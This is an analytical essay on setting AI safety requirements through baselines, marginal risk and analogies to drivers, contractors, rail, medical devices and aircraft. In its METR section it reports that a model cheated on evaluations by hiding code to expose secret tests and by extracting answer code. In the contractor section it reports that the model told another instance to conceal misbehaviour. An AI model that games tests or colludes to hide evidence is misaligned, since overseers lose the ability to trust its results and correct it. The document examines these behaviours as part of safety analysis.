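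The Code's main protection against chains of small increases is that a newer model can become a reference only after "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". On the most natural reading, a sibling that skipped parts of the process has not completed it, so it can't be a reference. All ten releases would then have to be compared with the original at 58 per cent, and by the third or fourth the increase would be hard to call minor. But the text doesn't explicitly forbid chains. A developer might argue that its sibling completed every part of the process that applied to it, and it would help if the AI Office ruled out that reading.

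A developer can still move the baseline by assessing a stronger model in full, finding it acceptable and using it as the next reference. Whether risk then drifts upwards depends on the acceptance criteria. If they are fixed, each new reference has to meet the same standard. But developers write these criteria themselves and may revise them if they record and explain the change. Requiring a full assessment therefore ensures that developers examine small increases in risk, but they can still accept each one.

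Comparing models one at a time can also miss growth in total risk. The smaller sibling may be no more dangerous per user than the reference model, but if it costs a tenth as much, far more people may use it, including criminals. The Code lists reach as a factor that increases systemic risk, so a careful developer should count a large price cut under the test for other reasons, even though it would not see a reason to do so in the benchmark results.

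### Anthropic's trigger for a closer look

Anthropic used a relative rule for a narrower purpose, to decide when a model needed thorough testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its former frontier safety framework, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

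- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with at least four times the computing power. Anthropic calls this measure "effective compute".
- Six months of better prompting, further training and similar improvements had accumulated since the last assessment.

A model below both lines needed no further testing, unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

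This trigger handles small steps well because the baseline stays in place until the next comprehensive assessment. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The releases then have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so the fourth triggers a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each release only with its predecessor, none would have triggered one. The six-month limit covers gains that the automated tests might miss. An earlier version set the limit at three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

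The factor of four was less exact than it looks, because Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question. It also determined when to investigate a model, rather than limiting the model's risk. The investigation compared the model with fixed capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the number. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic should have published an analysis. But the company now also publishes a Risk Report every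 three to six months, covering all its publicly released models, even if the latest is only a small improvement. A series of minor improvements will therefore be analysed on a schedule, which is arguably a better safeguard against accumulated risk than a number that few outsiders could have calculated. However, the policy doesn't set a pass mark for those reports.

### When the comparison is with a rival

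Developers also compare their models with what other companies have released. The usual term is marginal risk, the extra risk that one model adds to the risk that already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into hospital networks, withholding an equally capable one may prevent few attacks.

The clearest example is an exemption in the EU Code's security rules. Developers must normally protect a model from theft, but the European Commission exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the inferior model, and the developer's other safety duties still apply. Deciding what counts as inferior is difficult because a model can match another on narrow cyber tasks but trail it on full simulated attacks, as AISI's tests of one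 open-weight model showed. A closed model could therefore be inferior to a public one on one kind of test and superior on the other. For cyber risk, a cautious developer would claim the exemption only if its model were inferior on both.

Other competitor clauses let a company relax its own rules. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of those requirements, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is not to deploy models with "High" capability until their risks are sufficiently minimised. Before adjusting any requirement, the company would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.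 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause may change, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces how Anthropic's clause has grown since the first policy in 2023. That policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. By version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

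As Williams and Freund explain, before Version 3 Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from more modest commitments and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and a separate oversight trust to approve the Risk Report. It also promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own contribution is small.

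### The case for marginal risk, and the trouble with the baseline

The strongest argument for using marginal risk is that a safety rule should change what actually happens. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this is a real problem, and they prefer an honest condition to a promise that the company would break. Comparisons are also more practical, because nobody can estimate the absolute probability of a major cyber-attack very well. If testers give two models the same tools and time, some of the errors affect both results and partly cancel.

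The argument is weaker when several companies use it at once. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company can't prevent the risks from a rival's model. But if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can cite the other's as the baseline and call its own contribution small. The risk could be avoided if neither released its model, but neither company's analysis would show this.

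If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose each new release raises the expected number of serious attacks by 2 per cent, and every developer treats 2 per cent as negligible. After 35 releases the number has doubled without anyone breaking a rule. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect under Anthropic's more flexible policy, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign*. Williams and Freund warn that an escape clause based on marginal risk would also give a company a reason to argue that an increase was small even when it wasn't.

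These objections seem decisive against using marginal risk as the only test for release. They are much weaker against the EU's security exemption, where holding back a model can no longer change the baseline because the public model is already available and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than its rival prevents a full race to the bottom, but the rival's behaviour still determines how low OpenAI's safeguards may go. Anthropic's promise to admit high absolute risk at least makes the total visible, though it doesn't oblige the company to act on it.

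### Holding the baseline still

One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline. For its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with full access to a model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023. Later models then can't raise the baseline, so the comparison captures the combined effect of several generations. Anthropic acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Testers would need a control group without the AI help that has become ordinary since 2023. Version 3.4 still mentions the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons.

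A fixed baseline is more practical for the example agent's conduct, because the security firm has its own logs. Suppose version 1 touched machines outside its authorised scope in ten of its million runs last year. The firm could require that each version do so no more often than the one before, but if it tolerated a 10 per cent rise each time, the rate would nearly double after seven rises. Comparing every version with version 1 would prevent that. Comparing it with the best version so far would be stricter, because each improvement would become the new limit.

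Even for this simple comparison, the firm would need about 300,000 test runs without a violation to be 95 per cent confident before release that a new version's rate is below one in 100,000. It would also have to track the total number of violations, because if customers doubled their use, an unchanged rate would mean twenty a year instead of ten. And the firm can't tell from the logs whether ten were acceptable to begin with. If one of the ten could shut down a hospital's network, the firm needs a limit that doesn't depend on version 1.

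## Can requirements be carried over by analogy from people or other technologies?

A developer with no acceptable earlier model can look outside AI for a standard. There are already established rules for people who drive cars, work in laboratories or test networks for weaknesses. The security firm could require the example agent to be at least as careful as a good human tester. Whether this works depends on how closely the agent resembles the tester in the ways that make the tester safe.

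### What makes an analogy strong enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they have some further similarity. That support can be strong or weak. In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse analysed it by sorting the features of the two systems into three groups. One of her examples compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls:

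- The positive analogy is the set of features that both systems clearly have. Molecules and billiard balls both move and collide.
- The negative analogy is the set of known differences. Billiard balls have colours and molecules don't.
- The neutral analogy is everything that nobody has compared yet.

Scientists get new predictions from the neutral analogy, which covers the features of a familiar system that the new one may or may not share. A borrowed requirement that relies on these features can go wrong without anyone noticing. Hesse added that the shared features must help cause the expected behaviour in the familiar system, and that no known difference may remove that cause in the new one.

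To apply this, an engineer can list the shared features, show that they cause the safe or unsafe behaviour, write an extra requirement for each known difference, and test whatever nobody has compared. Suppose human testers in hospitals follow a rule never to scan bedside devices that are treating patients. The agent's scans send the same kind of network traffic as a human tester's, and that traffic is what can crash a device, so the rule carries over. One known difference is that the agent can scan hundreds of machines at once, so the firm adds a speed limit. Nobody knows whether the agent would recognise a bedside device that the hospital had mislabelled, so the firm has to test that.

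Human testers rarely steal customers' files because conscience, training and fear of prosecution deter them. The firm has no grounds to assume that the agent has equivalents, so it would be a weaker argument to say that the agent will rarely copy files to an outside address because it has the same access as human testers.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of self-driving cars have tried to write a requirement that refers to people. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of these principles. The department regards "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or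 distracted. But two engineers could easily disagree about whether a car meets that standard, and the department found no clear definition of it when it asked for evidence.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive only after the cars have been authorised and are on the road. The draft instead breaks the phrase down into behaviours that an examiner can look for, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete comparison, with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

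The draft also addresses differences between cars and people, broadly in line with Hesse's account. One principle is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design. Another is that any human data developers use for comparison should come from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The weak point is the causal step in the analogy. The department's view that vehicles showing the right behaviours will together be as safe as careful drivers is still an assumption. A car could show all the right behaviours in its test and later crash because of a sensor fault that no human driver could have.

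The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The trade association techUK supports using behaviours instead of numbers but wants more guidance on applying them. Parliament must still approve the final version, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

### A driver who never looks away

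Waymo, a US robotaxi company, made the human standard precise by building a mathematical model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how the company uses it:

1. Researchers fitted the model's response time to data from attentive human drivers. It follows a straight line, response time = a + b × ramp-up time, where ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A smaller a gives a faster driver and so a stricter standard. Waymo uses a smaller a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles.
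2. Waymo runs its software and the model through the same simulated emergencies, all of which another road user causes. The model brakes, swerves left and swerves right, and Waymo counts whichever attempt ends best.
3. The software passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model within each group of similar scenarios. Good results with cars therefore can't make up for bad results with cyclists.

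This standard is demanding because every real driver looks away sometimes. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when responding to another driver's mistake. But the test covers only reactions to other people's surprising actions. Waymo uses other methods to check for sensor failures and other system faults, which makes sense because the model driver has no sensors.

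A collision in January 2026 showed how much that restriction matters. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that the model driver would have hit the child at about 14. The US road safety regulator planned to investigate whether the car had exercised appropriate caution in a school zone, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, but Waymo's comparison can't settle that because it starts only at that moment.

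Waymo also publishes its collision record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with these results:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

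The human figures cover all drivers in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes, about a third, that people don't report to the police. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the record gives little evidence of how safe the cars would be on country roads, because they drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

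The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on those roads. They don't directly show whether the cars meet the "careful and competent" standard, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. But careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's to match Waymo, so its cars may well meet the higher standard for injury crashes too.

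Self-driving cars can have a good average safety record even when a whole fleet shares an error. The school district in Austin, Texas, identified at least 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). If one person misunderstands the rule about stopped buses, the mistake doesn't spread to other drivers, but cars running the same software can all make it. Injury statistics won't show such an error until somebody gets hurt.

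The security firm could copy Waymo's method by watching experienced testers, well rested and with the scope list in front of them, handle several hundred ambiguous situations, such as shared accounts and links to suppliers. It would then require that, in each type of situation, the agent leave its authorised scope no more often than the testers did. The firm would need separate tests for faults that human testers don't have, such as obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a file.

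### Measuring a model's work in human hours

Like AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks, METR's version for software work uses people as a unit of measurement. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as described in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

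probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model runs. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

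The measure relies on an analogy: whatever makes a task long for people, such as many steps that can each go wrong, should also make it hard for a model. This assumes that the model does the same task as the person, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests of its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its usual harness, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

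| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

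How to count cheating depends on the requirement. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure. Someone writing a limit on hacking ability should be wary of that rule, because breaking into a test environment is itself a sign of that ability. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet a requirement that "the model's time horizon shall be below 24 hours" under METR's usual rule, but not under the other two. For a requirement about conduct, the number of cheating attempts is more informative than the time horizon, although METR believes the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

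### A person with the tools people already have

For misuse, the natural comparison is a person with ordinary tools but no AI. The model's marginal risk depends on how much it would help that person. Researchers can test this by giving the model to some people and not to others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know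 which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people finished that this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

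Other results point to a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

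If a regulator had required that "access to the model shall not more than double the share of novices who complete the core tasks", the trial would not have shown that the models met the requirement, because it couldn't rule out more than a doubling. Someone who read "no significant difference" as "no difference" would pass them anyway. The acceptance criterion should be that the top of the confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates is below two. If AI made no difference and about 6 per cent of people completed the tasks, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of meeting that criterion.

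Even a large trial can support a requirement only for the people, tools and time it covers. These participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Experts or a well-funded group might get far more help from the same models, and newer models might help novices more. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". For the example agent, a trial comparing novice hackers with and without the underlying model would provide useful evidence about misuse, but none about what the agent does when nobody is directing it.

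### Is an agent like an employee or contractor?

The firm could hire a person to do the example agent's job, so it might start from its rules for contractors. A human tester gets a written scope, an account with limited permissions, a supervisor and a log of everything they do. Permissions and logs carry over well because they don't depend on what the tester thinks or intends. An account that can't open the payroll database blocks any user, whether a person or an AI agent, honest or not.

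Supervision carries over only partly. With a million runs a year and, say, 300 commands in each, the agent issues more than 800,000 commands a day. At five seconds per check, the firm would need about 140 reviewers working eight hours every day. Supervisors can approve the few riskiest actions and check samples of the rest, but software has to do most of the monitoring.

Errors also spread differently when one model does the work of many people. Suppose 1,000 customers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new rule about suppliers' systems. On average, one contractor will misread it, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If one model with the same chance of misreading the rule serves all 1,000 customers, the average number affected is still one, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every customer is affected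 at the same time.

Companies often guard against mistakes and fraud by having a second employee check the first one's work. This works less well with two copies of one model, because they may share the same blind spots and might help each other hide something. Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, but worried that later models might learn to evade detection. A company that uses an AI agent should therefore not rely on a copy of it as the only reviewer.

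The law deters contractors from breaking into a supplier's network because they could lose their careers or go to prison. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. Its training may make it unlikely to break rules, but training is a different cause from legal deterrence and needs its own evidence. The law can still deter the firm that runs the agent.

Each difference calls for a requirement that a contractor's rules would not include (the numbers are only examples):

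| Difference | Extra requirement |
|---|---|
| Many copies run at once | The firm shall be able to stop every run within one minute |
| The agent acts faster than people can read | Software shall block connections outside the authorised scope before they open |
| Copies share errors | A new version shall run on no more than 1 per cent of customers' networks in its first week |
| Punishment doesn't deter the agent | The firm shall be liable for damage, and no safeguard shall depend on the agent fearing punishment |

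With these additions, the contractor comparison is a reasonable starting point, but the firm could take it too far, for instance by giving the agent wider permissions after a year of good conduct. A contractor is still the same person after that year, whereas the firm may have replaced the model inside the agent.

### Finding requirements and justifying them

The choice of comparison influences which requirements people think of. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI reviewed 55 analogies for AI. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), he sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise, which are broadly what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its effects. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts some of his examples, such as AI as "our creation"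 and AI as an "agent". Maas considers none of these terms strictly right or wrong, but he argues that they could determine the shape of AI policy and that policymakers should choose them carefully.

An engineer who thinks of the example agent as a contractor will probably write rules about permissions and conduct. One who thinks of it as a power tool will want a guard and an emergency stop, and may forget that the agent chooses its own next step. The firm is less likely to miss a whole type of requirement if it uses several comparisons.

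This suggests a more limited defence of analogy, that it can help engineers find requirements, which they then justify by other means. Scientists have long used analogy this way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Kepler and Maxwell often thought in analogies, but their theories still had to fit the observations. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates conceptual uses of analogy from predictive ones. Quite a loose comparison can give an engineer ideas, but predicting that the agent will behave like a contractor requires Hesse's causal link.

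For example, human testers usually have a phone number to call when they aren't sure whether a machine is in scope. That suggests a requirement for the agent: "When the agent cannot tell whether a machine is within its authorised scope, it shall stop and ask the customer's security team." Human testers' use of this practice is no evidence that it will work for an agent, which might be confidently wrong and never ask. The firm has to test how often the agent recognises an ambiguous case, and whether asking keeps it out of other people's systems.

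## How do other industries approve a product that is the first of its kind?

An analogy can suggest a requirement, but someone still has to justify it. Regulators of trains, medical devices and aircraft have faced this problem for decades. In all three industries, it is usually easier to get approval by comparing the new product with an accepted one. The procedures differ mainly in what the regulator asks for when no comparison works.

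### Railways: one hazard at a time

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers significant changes to railways, including new kinds of train. The company making the change must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do so in three ways:

- **Codes of practice:** the company follows written rules that the rail industry widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard.
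- **Similar reference system:** the company compares its system with one already in use.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** the company estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then judges the result against set criteria.

The company may use different methods for different hazards on the same train. An independent assessor checks the work but is not allowed to dictate the method.

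A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must also be similar to those of the new system. If it meets these tests, the company can take the new system's safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or record. These tests are stricter than the EU's rule on safe reference models for AI, under which an older model can qualify even if nobody has assessed it.

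The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, considers service history alone unlikely to prove that a system with very low permitted failure rates is safe enough. The regulation's strictest design target, for electronic functions whose failure could directly kill many people, is one failure in a billion operating hours. Operators would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that target, and 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years to run that long. ORR therefore expects the company to confirm that the reference system was soundly engineered, and to hold the new system to the same safety requirements.

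The regulation also guards against small changes that add up. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant.

### Why driverless trains ended up with explicit estimation

In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) applied the three methods to driverless main-line trains. As part of an EU-funded research project, they studied software that drives the train, responds to incidents in the driver's place and supplies route data. They then worked through what could happen if each function failed.

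Codes of practice were enough to address a few hazards. Trains already have protection equipment that stops them from speeding or passing the point they have permission to reach. The equipment works the same way whether a person or an automated system is driving, so it controls those two hazards completely as long as its input data are correct. But most codes assume a human driver in the cab, and none covers driverless trains in complex railway environments.

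The team found no suitable reference system for any hazard. Driverless metros differ too much from main lines in their use and surroundings. The team used metro safety analyses for ideas and handled most hazards by explicit estimation. For each function, it set a maximum failure rate based on how severe the resulting accident could be, and allowed a higher rate where something independent of the software would reduce the danger. For example, a train waiting at a platform without its holding brake can roll only if the track slopes.

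This work exposed a problem in the design. The designers had assumed they could build the driving software to the lowest and cheapest safety level, but the team couldn't confirm that this level was good enough. An earlier project had already raised safety concerns about the same software. But its safety engineers had done little more than give the designers a list of hazards, and some of the concerns were still unresolved in the next specification.

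The study is a design-stage analysis, so it isn't evidence that a regulator would approve such a train. But it shows that an existing metro can serve as a precedent for only a little of a novel system, even when both are driverless and run on rails.

### "At least as good overall"

France has a rule that sounds simpler, which engineers know as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Current French guidance calls it GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for guided transport, explains how the rule applies to metros and trams. A new system's overall safety must at least equal the existing level or that of comparable systems. The company must also allow for improvements in good practice and lessons from experience, so matching an old tram's safety level may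 no longer be enough.

"Overall" means that a company can compensate for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another. But STRMTG doesn't let the company offset a higher risk of accidents that affect many people, such as derailments, with fewer accidents to individuals. It also doesn't let the company count the lives saved when people take the tram instead of driving, because it expects that to make future systems less safe.

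Both limits would matter for AI. The security firm couldn't excuse a higher chance of shutting down a hospital's network by pointing to fewer small breaches of scope, and an AI developer couldn't claim credit for drawing customers away from a more dangerous rival. The developer's claim resembles the argument for judging a model by its marginal risk.

If no existing system is comparable to a new tram system, the company must analyse the new system's risks explicitly. STRMTG doesn't think numbers alone can show that a whole system is safe, because too many factors interact, but it accepts that they may be the best approach for a single function.

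STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) covers automated road vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. A reference system must have operated for at least two years with good results. The company must analyse every route separately, since each has its own traffic, speeds and road users. For the example agent, this would mean checking each customer's network before the first run there, even if it had an excellent record elsewhere.

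### Medical devices: equivalence and its chains

In the United States, most makers of moderate-risk medical devices use a procedure called 510(k). The maker must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the new device, other makers can use it as a predicate.

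The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without a clinical trial, based on its similarity to earlier devices, called predicates. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. In metal-on-metal implants, a metal ball moves in a metal cup, and wear can release metal into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

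Each comparison in such a chain can look reasonable even when the latest device differs greatly from anything that doctors have tested in patients. Researchers studied this one case because it went badly, and many devices cleared in the same way have caused no such trouble. But in 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found that 510(k) generally wasn't designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and it recommended replacing the procedure.

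The maker of a new type of device with no predicate can use the FDA's De Novo route if the risk is low or moderate. The FDA assesses the device itself and writes "special controls", which are requirements for the whole type. One example is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* describes as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. When the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2018, the special controls included clinical performance data, operator training and a protocol for handling changes to the device.

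The first device then becomes a predicate, but later devices must meet the special controls as well as pass the comparison with a predicate. That should limit drift, because the tenth device in the chain must meet the same written list as the second. But the list reflects what the FDA knew when it had only one device to examine.

### Has generative AI gone through De Novo?

As of summer 2026, no device based on generative AI appears to have gone through De Novo. The nearest case, UpDoc's software, used 510(k) instead. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 for managing insulin, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced it in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software to use large language models that patients interact with directly.

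UpDoc's design helps explain how such a new product could qualify. The platform builds on previously approved tools for managing diabetes medication, according to Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* cites the FDA's decision summary, which separates two parts of the software. One handles the conversation and logs blood sugar, meals and symptoms. The other carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined, so the new language model doesn't choose the dose.

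Software that blocks the example agent from connecting to anything outside its scope would divide the work in a similar way. Dividing the work reduces the novelty but doesn't remove it. If UpDoc's model logged a blood sugar reading incorrectly, the dosing software could apply the correct rule to that faulty reading.

Other generative products are at earlier stages. Limbic sells Unpacked under an FDA pilot scheme, but the product has not been authorised so far. Innolitics expects data from the product's use to support a later 510(k) or De Novo application. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's system for reading chest X-rays has a "breakthrough" designation. That designation isn't permission to sell the system.

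In a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA also proposes a "competency assessment" that borrows from the training of physicians. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. Makers might also have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model after release. The FDA would expect more of devices that act more autonomously and whose errors could do more harm, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) finds that the risk framework leaves many important questions open. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026, so none of this is a requirement yet.

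### Aircraft: the Boeing 787's batteries

Aircraft makers have to meet a long list of published standards. When those standards are inadequate or inappropriate for a "novel or unusual design feature", the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for the feature under section 21.16 of the US aviation rules. These are intended to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards.

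The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) covers the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The general battery rules dated from 1965, and the agency had added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in the late 1970s after a series of fires and failures. Airlines had little experience with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA looked at problems in other industries, such as mobile phones and electric cars. Overcharging could set off thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. Draining a battery too far could permanently reduce its capacity, and in some types the liquid inside could burn. The FAA had issued similar conditions for the Airbus A380 in 2006.

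The FAA set nine conditions for the 787, including these:

- The design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.
- Explosive or toxic gases must not build up in hazardous quantities.
- The heat from a short circuit, in the whole battery or a single cell, must not endanger the aircraft's structure or essential systems.
- The charging system must prevent overheating and overcharging, and must disconnect the battery automatically if a fault occurs.

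Most of the conditions describe a result and leave the design to Boeing. When the FAA published a draft, a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, asked for a guaranteed means of putting out a battery fire in flight. It attached the FAA's own research from 2006, which showed that a fairly small fire could make lithium-ion cells release flammable liquid. The FAA replied that its conditions were intended to prevent fires, and it changed nothing in response to any of the union's comments.

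In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later another overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. Authorities grounded the fleet for about three months. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two had done so before the fleet reached 100,000 hours.

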